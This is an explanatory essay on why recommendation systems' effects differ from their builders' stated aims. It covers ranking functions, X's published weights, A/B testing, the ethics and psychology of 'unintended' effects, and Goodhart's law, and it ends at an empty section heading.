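# The gap between designers' intentions and deployed effects in recommendation systems

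## How a recommendation system is built, tested and steered

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query, and usually starts when the user opens the app. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, trace the technique to the "collaborative filtering" programs of the 1990s, which looked for patterns across users such as "people who liked this also liked that". Social media, video and music services, news aggregators and online shops now use later versions of it. These systems' effects often differ from what their builders say they wanted, and explaining the difference requires some knowledge of what the builders make.

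Most recommendation systems are built to serve several goals at once. In *Value and Impact of Recommender Systems*, Jannach and Zanker (2022) name better matches between people and items, less information overload, higher sales and better customer retention, and point out that these benefits go to different parties. On a hotel-booking site, one ranked list has to serve the traveller, who wants the room that suits them best; a hotel chain, which wants to fill whichever property is half empty that month; and the site's operator, which would rather sell the room that pays it the highest commission.

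In public, companies tend to describe their aims in terms of benefits to users. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told a California court in February 2026 that the way to work is to "build useful services for people to connect with their family and friends", according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

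### One request, step by step

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how one of China's largest short-video platforms works, without naming it. More than 400 million people use it every day. A typical user is shown about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends about 1.8 hours in the app. The company earns money from advertising and from commissions on the virtual gifts that viewers send to live-streamers and the goods that creators sell through their videos. Income from all three grows with use of the app.

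Each time a user opens the app or swipes down the feed, the phone requests more videos from the company's servers. The servers begin with candidate retrieval, a fast, rough search that narrows billions of videos to several million that might suit this user. Most systems keep far fewer candidates, typically a few hundred to a few thousand according to Stray and colleagues. Before this search, moderators and their software have already removed items that break the platform's rules.

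A model then predicts how long the user would watch each candidate and whether they would like or share it. It bases these predictions on features of the video, on context such as location, season and time of day, and on the user's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents preferences inferred from their past behaviour. A formula combines the predictions for each video into a single score, and the system sorts the videos by score. Many systems then make final adjustments, for instance to spread out clips on the same subject.

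The system sends the ten to twenty top-ranked videos to the phone. The first starts playing at once, full screen, and replays if the user does nothing. The company logs what the user watches, likes and skips, and uses those records to update the embedding and retrain the models. Recommendations shape behaviour, and the recorded behaviour trains later recommendations, a cycle engineers call a feedback loop.

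X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow the same steps in more detail. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced one reply through the 2025 version. The reply is by a paying subscriber, and the system considers it for a viewer who does not follow that subscriber. It is one of some 1,700 candidates and comes from one of about 35 sources of posts by accounts the viewer does not follow. Filters drop it if it is more than 48 hours old or if the viewer has already seen it. Other services attach information, including the author's subscriber status and a measure of how closely the post fits the viewer's interests. A model estimates the probability of 15 actions, and the code combines these estimates into a score.

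The code then multiplies the post's score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original score. These are default values, which X can override on its live service. If X has switched them on, further filters remove posts that its language model Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The remaining posts go into the timeline alongside advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

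An adjustment of this kind can also carry a one-off decision by staff. In 2022 the Chinese platform wanted to promote short clips in which celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a constant to the score of those clips:

Score = f(user, video, context) + b

Here f is the ordinary scoring function and b is a small positive number whose value the company did not disclose to the researchers. The clip still had to outscore other videos to appear, and the bonus ended for each user once one such clip had reached their feed.

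### The scoring formula

At the centre of all this stands the ranking function, the formula that scores each candidate item for a user. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write X's version as

S = Σₖ wₖ pₖ

The score of one item for one user is S = Σₖ wₖpₖ, where k is a type of action, such as a like, a repost or a reply. pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action k on the item, and wₖ is the weight of that action, or how much the platform values it. Σₖ means adding up weight times probability for every type of action.

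In 2023 X published weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, among others. In an invented example with two posts and only these three actions, each post's score is the sum of each action's predicted probability multiplied by its weight. The model gives the first post a 20 per cent chance of a like, 5 per cent of a repost and 1 per cent of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.285. The second post has chances of 5, 1 and 3 per cent, so it scores 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.44 and ranks higher because replies are weighted so heavily. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply cut to 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, the first post now scores 0.20 and the second 0.185, so their order reverses even though the posts and the user are the same.

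The example exaggerates what such a change does to a whole feed. When Li and Gao ran the 2026 weights through their reconstruction of the 2023 system, the order of posts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old order). Still, platforms change their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Weights can also be negative. In the notes to its released code, X (2026) gives negative weights to predicted blocking, muting and reporting, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower.

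Li and Gao distinguish estimating the probabilities from setting the weights. Estimating the probabilities is a forecasting task, and the platform can eventually check the forecasts against its log. Setting the weights is a judgement by the platform about what each reaction is worth. Data can inform that judgement only after somebody has decided what the weights should achieve, and even then the statistics are hard. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that platforms often want the weights that would bring the most users back over the long run, and that practitioners have no agreed way of finding them.

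The industry calls the actions in the formula engagement. Cunningham and colleagues define engagement as an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent watching. Stray and colleagues add that companies choose these behaviours on the assumption that they correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Ranking functions rarely use engagement terms alone. A full function often has hundreds of other terms, including item quality scores and predictions of how the user would answer a survey question, such as whether the post was worth their time.

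### Four levels of goals

Cunningham and colleagues drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms to show that the common claim that a platform "maximises" something can refer to four different levels, each with its own measures and timescale. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to an example from Stray and colleagues, a news service whose designers want readers to understand more than one political perspective.

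| Level | Time span | Typical measures | The news service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide goal | Quarters or years | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking items | Survey measures of readers' hostility towards political opponents |
| Holdout goal | 6–12 months | Difference in daily users or quality between users with and without a team's changes | Diversity of the articles shown, compared with users who never got the changes |
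| Launch metric | 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality in an experiment | Rise in the diversity score, with no more than a set loss of engagement |
| Weights in the ranking function | Each request | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | Weight on a model's prediction that a list of articles is diverse |

Daily active users, the most common entry in the top row, measures retention, which is how often users choose to come back. Retention is measured per user, unlike engagement, which is measured per item, and a change can raise one while lowering the other.

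The team gets from the top of the table to the bottom in several steps. A computer can't measure "understanding several perspectives" directly, so the team first writes a question for paid raters, such as "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" The raters' answers become training data for a model that predicts the answer for any list of articles. Engineers build that prediction into the ranking function and test the result on a small share of users. At every level the team uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for its aim. The plan also assumes that readers currently see too narrow a range of perspectives and that a wider range would make them more tolerant. Stray and colleagues call the evidence for both assumptions mixed.

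Product teams typically choose the metrics, and the ranking weights follow the platform's business goals. When diversity rises but engagement falls in a test, the team has no formula for deciding whether the gain is worth the loss, so it has to persuade colleagues that it is. If it succeeds, it may set a "guardrail", a limit on how much other teams' later changes can reduce diversity. Users and outsiders seldom take part in these decisions, but there are exceptions. In one project, which matched surplus supermarket food to volunteer drivers and food banks, representatives of the groups concerned helped define the ranking function.

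### A/B tests and holdouts

Companies use A/B tests to make most decisions about a feed. The company picks some users at random, gives them the changed system, and compares them with users who keep the old one. Because the groups are random, a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the change.

For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They report that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. A test can last from three days to three months, but at 13 organisations surveyed in 2019, most ran for two weeks or less. Companies care about effects over quarters and years, so Sigerson and colleagues describe the standard problem as using seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to estimate how a ranking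 change will affect daily active users six months later. Companies base launch decisions on those estimates and on judgements about costs and benefits that the metrics leave out.

The choice of metric can determine whether a team keeps a change. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos for clicks alone and began ranking them for a combination of clicks and watch time. By YouTube's own account, clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long term. A team that judged the change on two weeks of clicks would have rejected it.

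To measure effects beyond a fortnight, companies keep holdouts, groups of users who go without a set of changes for months or years. Twitter kept one group on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards, and a 2022 analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that its members saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than other users. Results like this are a large part of why platforms rank by predicted engagement. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of engagement predictions, because the ordinary feed has many other ingredients. Holdouts are also expensive to maintain, and they deny some users what the company believes is a better product.

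Pinterest, the image-sharing service, uses both slow and fast measures in its effort to get new content seen. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes a long-running holdout in which one group gets no fresh content. The comparison group loses the same amount of content, picked at random, so the groups differ in how fresh their content is but not in how much is available. The company uses this comparison to assess long-term value, but engineers cannot wait for it every time they make a change. They also track whether new items "graduate", meaning that their engagement value has gone from uncertain to predictable, and base launch decisions on a faster metric from ordinary A/B tests.

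When a system has several goals, people can describe it in ways that sound contradictory. Zuckerberg testified in February 2026 that increasing engagement time on Instagram was not Meta's goal, Semafor's *Meta CEO testifies in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reported. The plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily use per person rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 by 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*; Zuckerberg disputed the lawyer's account of them. In August, a Meta executive told a Tennessee jury that Instagram's algorithm is not tuned to maximise time spent, and that Instagram's advertising would be less lucrative if it were, MLex (2026) reported. The milestones cover the whole product, while the executive was talking about the ranking function. A company can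 leave minutes out of its ranking formula and still plan for minutes to rise, because a feed tuned for other reactions may also keep people on the app longer.

An aim such as connecting friends has to be turned into a company-wide number, a launch metric and a set of weights before it affects anyone. People then use the resulting feed, and their behaviour trains the next version. When the outcome differs from what the builders said they wanted, where in this process does the difference arise?

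## What it means for an effect to be unintended

What it means for an effect to be unintended depends partly on what the builders wanted and expected at each step, and the word covers very different states of mind. An engineer who never imagined an effect and a manager who expected it but approved the launch anyway can both truthfully say that they did not intend it.

### Five cases

Suppose the team behind a video app raises the weight on predicted comments in its ranking function, and users then see more quarrels. This effect could be described in any of five ways, depending on what the team wanted and knew when it launched the change.

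| Case | The decision-maker at the time | The comment weight |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Aimed at the effect, either for its own sake or as a means to something else | The team wants quarrels, because people who quarrel come back to check for replies |
| Foreseen and accepted | Expected the effect, did not aim at it, and went ahead | The team wants livelier conversation, expects some of it to be hostile, and launches |
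| Foreseeable but not considered | Did not think of the effect, though a reasonably careful person in the same position would have | Nobody asks which videos draw the most comments, although an afternoon with the company's logs would have shown that hostile ones do |
| Recognised only afterwards | Could have named the effect as a possibility, but could not have known without running the system whether it would happen | The logs show no link between comments and hostility. Creators slowly learn to provoke, and an analyst notices a year later |
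| Not reasonably foreseeable | Had no information that would have led a careful person to think of the effect | Two years later a new political movement organises raids on its opponents through comment threads, as no earlier group had done |

Whether an effect was foreseeable depends on how much care one can reasonably expect, given the information available and how hard it was to get more, not on what anyone actually thought. Honest people can therefore disagree about it. The label "recognised only afterwards" should cover only effects that could not have been discovered without running the system, since every unexpected effect is recognised afterwards, if at all. A team is not at fault for failing to predict such effects, but it is at fault if it never looks for them.

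A classification also needs a date, because it can change. Once the analyst has shown the team the quarrels and the team keeps the weight unchanged, later quarrels are foreseen and accepted, even if earlier ones were not. All five cases assume that the new weights caused the rise in quarrels. If quarrels rose because of an election and would have risen just as much under the old weights, there is no effect to classify.

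### Merton's five sources

Modern discussion of the subject starts with the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" in 1936. Merton wrote that, strictly speaking, the consequences of an action are only those parts of the resulting situation that would not have occurred without it. An A/B test tries to measure these consequences. Merton added that consequences depend on both the action and the surrounding conditions. The same ranking change can therefore have different consequences in two countries. He then gave five reasons why people fail to anticipate consequences. The recommendation examples below are invented.

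An effect is most plainly unintended when designers do not know about the conditions that produce it. For example, a video service might expand into a country where families share one phone, without its engineers knowing this. A father's crime videos and his child's cartoons then train the same profile, and the service recommends both kinds of video to the child.

Error includes misjudging the situation and assuming that a method that worked before will work again. For example, an online shop finds that "people also bought" lists work well for books, so it extends them to garden and cleaning chemicals. There, the lists can show the ingredients of a weapon together because some customers buy them together.

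Merton called the next source "the imperious immediacy of interest". Someone wants the immediate, foreseen result so much that they don't consider any others. For example, a team that is short of its quarterly target for viewing time might switch on autoplay for everyone without considering the effect on viewers' sleep.

Basic values can have the same effect, even without haste or greed. The founders of a news app might believe on principle that every publisher deserves an equal chance of reaching readers, and never consider the consequences. A hoax site then gets the same reach as a newspaper with fifty reporters.

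Finally, a prediction can change what it predicts. Merton's example was Karl Marx's forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer, which helped to inspire labour movements that worked against that outcome. On a recommendation platform, staff might announce that certain phrases in headlines predict clickbait and that posts containing them will rank lower. Publishers could then drop the phrases but keep posting clickbait, and the phrases would no longer predict it. A prediction can also make itself come true. If a model predicts few views for a new musician, the system shows the songs to few people, and few people play them.

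In *Unintended by Design*, an essay on how people in technology use the phrase "unintended consequences", Parvin and Pollock (2020) mention only ignorance, error and immediate interest from Merton's list of causes. Those three are enough to show that Merton's term "unanticipated" covers effects that people could have anticipated, as the team that forgot about sleep could have. Error and immediate interest usually lead to effects that were foreseeable but not considered, and so does ignorance when the missing fact was easy to find.

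### Intending and foreseeing

None of Merton's sources covers the team that expected the quarrels and launched anyway. Philosophers and theologians have long argued about how much it matters that someone who foresaw a harm did not aim at it. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a man may kill an attacker if he aims at saving his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The usual modern illustration compares two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's will, while the other bombs a military target, knowing that the blast will kill just as many civilians nearby. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first pilot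 and would allow the second to go ahead.

The traditional version of the doctrine of double effect has four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The person must not want the bad effect, and must avoid it if they can get the good effect without it. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The good must be large enough to make up for the harm. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that the person must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, even if that means taking on some risk or giving up some of the benefit.

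The conditions distinguish between two hypothetical news apps that both wake people at night. The first sends election results as they come in. Its team knows that some phones will buzz at 3 a.m., but the lost sleep plays no part in the plan, which works equally well if a user reads the alert at breakfast. The second app's team sends alerts at 3 a.m. on purpose, because people who wake then tend to scroll for an hour. The broken sleep is the means of getting them to scroll, so it is intended, even if every member of the team regrets it. Although the first team doesn't intend the lost sleep, it still fails in its duty to reduce the harm if it could easily add a setting that holds alerts until morning but doesn't.

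The doctrine excuses a foreseen but unwanted harm only if the good being sought is serious enough to justify it, though many people misread it as excusing any such harm. The encyclopedia gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may only want to stop the pain, but that pain could not justify the death.

A harder difficulty, known as the problem of closeness, is that a means and a side effect can be so closely linked that it is unclear which is which. Suppose that almost all the comments on the video app come from quarrels, and the team says that it wanted comments and merely foresaw quarrels. One test is whether the team would be content if comments rose and quarrels did not. It would be, so by this test the quarrels are a side effect. But the first bomber could pass the same test by claiming that he needed the civilians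 only to seem dead until the enemy surrendered. According to the encyclopedia, no clear solution has emerged. The problem is a practical one for a ranking team because a formula that rewards predicted comments will select quarrels whenever quarrels are the best predictor of comments. The more closely comments and quarrels are linked in the data, the weaker the team's claim that it wanted only comments.

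### What people ordinarily call intentional

People who have never heard of double effect seem to draw the line between intentional and unintentional harm elsewhere. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits, and that it will also harm the environment or, in the other version, help it. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and has the predicted effect.

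Most people who read about harm (82 per cent) said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while most who read about a benefit (77 per cent) said that he had not helped it intentionally. The chairman's knowledge and indifference were the same in both versions. Knobe found a similar split among 42 people who read about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill and moves soldiers either into or out of the line of fire. In that experiment, 77 per cent said the harm was intentional and 70 per cent said the rescue was not. Across both experiments, readers gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

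The result has held up well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two successful replications, one of which found a larger effect than the original (1.75 standard deviations against 1.45). In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) put the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. The harm was called intentional by 90.5 per cent and the help by 7.5 per cent. The gap was about 11 percentage points wider among people in managerial jobs and about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants. One attempt failed: in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh used 16 different scenarios with 416 Iranian students and did not find the effect. This is weak evidence, with 26 students per scenario, but it may mean that the effect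 depends on the story or the population.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Knobe thinks moral judgement shapes how people apply the word "intentionally". Two critics, Adams and Steadman, accept that people talk this way, as Knobe noted in a reply to them, but they doubt his explanation because readers may be adding their own assumptions about the chairman's attitudes. On either account, a user who says that a company harmed children "intentionally" may be expressing disapproval of a harm the company knew about, without claiming that anyone aimed to cause it. A spokesperson who replies that the company never intended harm is using the narrower sense, in which the harm must have been the aim, so the two can argue without disagreeing about any fact.

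The experiments don't show how people would judge a chairman who cared about the damage and took steps to limit it, which is closer to how most technology companies describe themselves. They do suggest that "we did not intend it" is only a partial excuse. In the German sample, the 110 people who said the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally still gave him an average blame rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6.

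### "Unintended" as an excuse

Parvin and Pollock argue that the phrase "unintended consequences" lets people avoid explaining themselves. They begin with a conversation, a composite of several they have had, between a feminist scholar and an enthusiast for "smart city" traffic control. She raises mass surveillance, hacking and the environmental impact of the sensors. She also asks what use it is to speed an ambulance to a hospital where the patient will wait for hours. He agrees that there are always unintended consequences, shrugs, and considers the matter closed. Their argument from this scene can be set out in five steps, the third of which is implicit in the essay.

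1. A person can anticipate an effect without intending it.
2. In common use "unintended" has taken the place of Merton's "unanticipated", so listeners tend to assume that an unintended effect was also an unexpected one.
3. People rightly go easier on those who could not have expected the harm they caused.
4. Developers and officials can often anticipate the harms of their projects, and sometimes do, but treat them as somebody else's department.
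5. So when they call such harms unintended, they receive a leniency that only people who could not have known deserve.

The first step is the same distinction that double effect relies on, and it is hard to dispute. For the second, Parvin and Pollock draw on the policy scholar Frank de Zwart, who traced how "unintended" replaced "unanticipated". He argued that the confusion suits academics too, because it is easier to reveal a side effect than to explain why an official who knew about it went ahead. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, a claim about how often developers could have known. The essay supports this claim with the composite conversation and examples such as the rise in domestic violence during coronavirus lockdowns, but it doesn't count cases. It shows that the excuse is available and that some people use it, but not how common it is.

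Parvin and Pollock call one form of the excuse the "angel trick". An angel carries out orders within a small area and claims no power over anything else. In the same way, the enthusiast says that surveillance is a matter for policy-makers and that hospital waiting times fall under another budget. Each statement may be true, but together they leave nobody responsible for the whole. Parvin and Pollock also observe that designers readily claim credit for side effects that turn out well. Knobe's readers, by contrast, gave the chairman almost no credit for a benefit he did not care about.

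### Hindsight

The best reply to Parvin and Pollock is that people do abuse the phrase, but the abuse is not easy to spot. Some effects could not have been foreseen, and once people know how things turned out, they overestimate how easy it was to see them coming, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Bias*, a review of a field with more than 800 papers, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three levels: misremembering one's own earlier forecast, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. They describe a patient who sues a doctor for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A second doctor, who has seen a later X-ray with an obvious tumour, testifies that the first doctor should have spotted it.

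The bias matters a great deal for judgements of negligence, as a formula that American courts often use makes clear. According to the judge Learned Hand, who proposed it in 1947, a defendant who skipped a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the loss if it happens. Suppose that a platform could have spent $200,000 on a study before launching a feature, and that the possible harm would cost $10 million. If the probability looked like 1 per cent at the time, P × L is $100,000 and skipping the study was reasonable. If a jury that knows about the harm puts the earlier probability at 5 per cent, P × L becomes $500,000 and the same decision looks negligent. All the figures here are invented, but hindsight acts on P in just this way.

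Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias with 76 Stanford students. One group listened to a planning committee discuss whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter, in case ice and debris caught under it and caused a flood. Other students heard nearly the same evidence presented as a trial, after the city had decided against hiring an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24 per cent of the planning group thought the city should hire the operator, while 56.9 per cent of the trial group thought it should have. The judge warned some of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no significant difference.

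Hindsight bias may be less general than the size of its literature suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* records three attempts to replicate the founding 1975 experiment, one successful and two failed. The psychologist Mark Rubin quotes Blank and colleagues, who concluded after their own 2026 study that the field had overestimated how general the bias is. Even so, the question of what a platform should have foreseen is close enough to the drawbridge experiment to justify some caution in answering it.

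Hindsight distorts judgements about what people could have foreseen, which weakens a critic's argument in 2026 that any sensible person in 2012 would have predicted a harm. A memo from 2012 that predicts the harm is not open to this objection, which is why companies' internal records matter so much in later disputes. But Roese and Vohs point out that people who know an outcome more readily recall the information that fits it, and somebody in a large company has usually warned about something. To judge how much notice a manager should have taken of one correct warning, it helps to know how many similar warnings proved wrong.

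According to Roese and Vohs, using later knowledge to judge an earlier choice may be an error, but using it to decide what to do now is learning. A doctor who sees a tumour on a second X-ray has to treat it. Similarly, a company that learns of a harm cannot excuse letting it continue by saying that it was once unforeseeable.

### Whose intention counts

Parvin and Pollock also object that people debating intent usually imagine a single person with one mind, and the reply from hindsight doesn't address this. Hundreds of people shape a large platform's feed. In the video app example, suppose that an engineer wants to predict comments more accurately, a product manager wants to meet the team's target for comments, and an executive wants more daily users. A safety analyst has written a memo predicting quarrels, but of the other three, only the product manager has read it. None of the four intended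 the quarrels. The product manager foresaw and accepted them. The engineer and the executive didn't consider them, though the quarrels were foreseeable if the two could reasonably have been expected to ask. The analyst foresaw them but had no power to stop the launch.

There are several ways to decide what a company, as opposed to its individual employees, intended or foresaw. One is to count only what was known to the people with authority to approve the launch. This matches how companies make decisions, but it rewards executives who arrange not to hear bad news. Another is to count everything that any employee knew, but among tens of thousands of staff somebody will have predicted almost anything, so hardly any effect would count as unforeseen. A third is to look at the targets, launch criteria and guardrails that the company has adopted. If those criteria reward comments and set no limit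 on hostility, the company has in effect decided in advance that quarrels will not block a launch, even if every employee dislikes quarrels.

The goals and criteria a company has adopted are probably the best guide to its aims, since they outlast the people who wrote them and determine which changes the company keeps. It is fair to say that a company knew about a warning if it reached someone whose job was to act on it or pass it on. This includes the analyst's memo in the example, but not a remark one engineer made to another over lunch. Both suggestions are debatable, so it is safest to specify whose aim or knowledge is meant.

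The ranking function has no intentions, so when retraining strengthens a pattern that no employee chose, whether the effect was intended depends on what was in the minds of the people who picked the training target and kept the system running.

### Harder examples

Two invented cases are easy to classify under this scheme. A shopping app puts the cheapest offer on the third page so that buyers will pay more. The overspending is intended, even if the team says it aims only at revenue, because the overspending produces the revenue. A video site recommends old lullabies to new parents, and two years later another firm sells a door lock that opens at a phrase from one of them. No careful person would have foreseen that playing the lullaby could unlock a door, but the site can no longer use that excuse after the first report of a burglary.

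Some effects are only partly foreseen. A marketplace might expect a new ranking to reduce small sellers' sales by 2 per cent, only for them to fall by 30 per cent. The marketplace foresaw and accepted the small loss. The other 28 points should be judged separately, by whether an ordinary test before launch would have revealed them.

Suppose an adviser tells a dating app company that a new matching rule has a one in a hundred chance of exposing some users to stalkers. The company launches the rule, and some users are exposed. The company foresaw and accepted the risk, but it did not expect the outcome. Hand's formula can be used to judge whether accepting the risk was reasonable, based on the one in a hundred estimate rather than a probability revised in hindsight.

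Good effects, like bad ones, can be foreseen without being intended. For example, a music service might start recommending little-known artists because their licences are cheap, and expect that some of them will earn a living from it. Some do, and the company announces that it has always worked to support new talent. The artists' income is still a side effect, because the company made the change to get cheaper licences.

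The hardest case to classify is a manager who suspects that a feature keeps children up at night and tells the research team not to study it. The manager can truthfully deny knowing about the effect, but the ignorance is deliberate, and it would be strange to judge it less harshly than knowledge. Someone who suspects a harm, avoids finding out and goes ahead has accepted the harm to the extent that they suspected it, so the effect belongs with those that were foreseen and accepted.

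## Why measurable goals depart from a team's aims

A team can be honest about its aims and look hard for harms, and still build a feed that does something the team didn't intend. The problem arises when the system searches thousands or millions of items for those that score highest on a proxy for the team's aims, such as predicted comments.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in an article on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Most people know the idea in the later words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when this happens. They write

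M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal, M is the measure, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. On a video app, G might be how much a video is worth to the viewer, and M how long the viewer watches. Across all videos the two may agree well. But the app shows only the videos with the highest M, and a video can get there either by being very good or by having a large ξ, for instance because the presenter promises a revelation and withholds it for forty minutes.

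The kind of video that gets most of the highest scores depends on how common very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are. If discrepancies follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that the measure keeps working under heavy selection. If they follow a power law, in which extreme values are far more common, and the goal has fewer extremes, most of the highest scores come from huge discrepancies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure higher no longer helps the goal, and strong when it damages the goal.

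For the dangerous case, they give a rough limit on how selective a team can safely be. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, the team should not pick a smaller share of items than √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, which most analysts would consider very good, the team can safely narrow its choice only to about the top half. With 0.99 it can narrow to the top 14 per cent, and narrowing to the top 1 per cent requires 0.99995. Feeds are much more selective. The Chinese video platform described earlier sends the phone ten to twenty videos out of several million candidates. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, however, the formula they give for that case allows a team with a correlation of 0.99 to pick roughly one item in 50 billion. A team that knows only the overall correlation cannot tell which case it is in.

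There is some evidence that the extremes are bad in practice. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal Facebook analysis of posts that users had rated "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2 per cent, "good" ratings were rarer than average and "bad" ratings more common. Reach is not the same as predicted engagement, but a strong Goodhart effect would produce this pattern.

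A measure can fail for reasons other than selection on noise. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a classification of these failures by Manheim and Garrabrant, which can be applied to a feed. A relationship that holds in the normal range may fail at the extremes. Someone who watches a cookery channel for twenty minutes a day probably likes it, but six hours a day may be a sign of insomnia. The measure and the goal may also be correlated without one causing the other. For example, close friends comment on each other's posts, but provoking strangers to comment does not make them closer. Finally, people who want an audience may learn what the measure rewards and supply it.

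### Users who watch more and value it less

Platforms usually treat what people do as evidence of what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question this assumption using the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host, who wants only to please, refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

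Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. The impulsive one, "system 1", reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective one, "system 2", thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. A session then runs as follows:

1. While system 2 is still interested, each item gives it an average value of v. Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could be doing instead.
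2. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost W.
3. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The user can leave only at an item that doesn't appeal to system 1.

The first part of the session, while system 2 is interested, lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. The second part, when the user would rather stop but hasn't, lasts p/(1 − p) items. This gives

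Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The table uses invented values (v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9) to show what happens as a platform increases only the moreishness of its content.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
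|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Sessions get longer as the user gets less out of them, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness (how much the content makes users want more) changes, sessions are always longest at the level where the user gains nothing.

Suppose the platform improves its content instead, so that q rises to 0.95 while p stays at zero. Session length and net value both double, to 20 items and a value of 20. A platform that sees sessions of about 20 items therefore can't tell from their length whether users are gaining a lot or almost nothing. Retention is little help either, because in this model users keep coming back as long as they gain anything.

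Some moreishness can be good for users. If moreish items are also more enjoyable (v = 2 + p), the user does best when p is about 0.68, with sessions of 12 items and a net value of 14.7. But sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.95, where the user watches nearly 30 items and gets no net value. A platform that raised p step by step, keeping each change that lengthened sessions, would go past 0.68 without noticing that users were getting less value.

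The platform in this model is designed to make its users happy, not to earn a profit, so greed is not needed to explain the gap. The model is theoretical, though, and assumes that the reflective self is right. Some people who regret an idle evening the next morning may still have been right to take it. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, raise a similar worry about chatbots trained on users' in-the-moment ratings.

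### What users said about Twitter's choices

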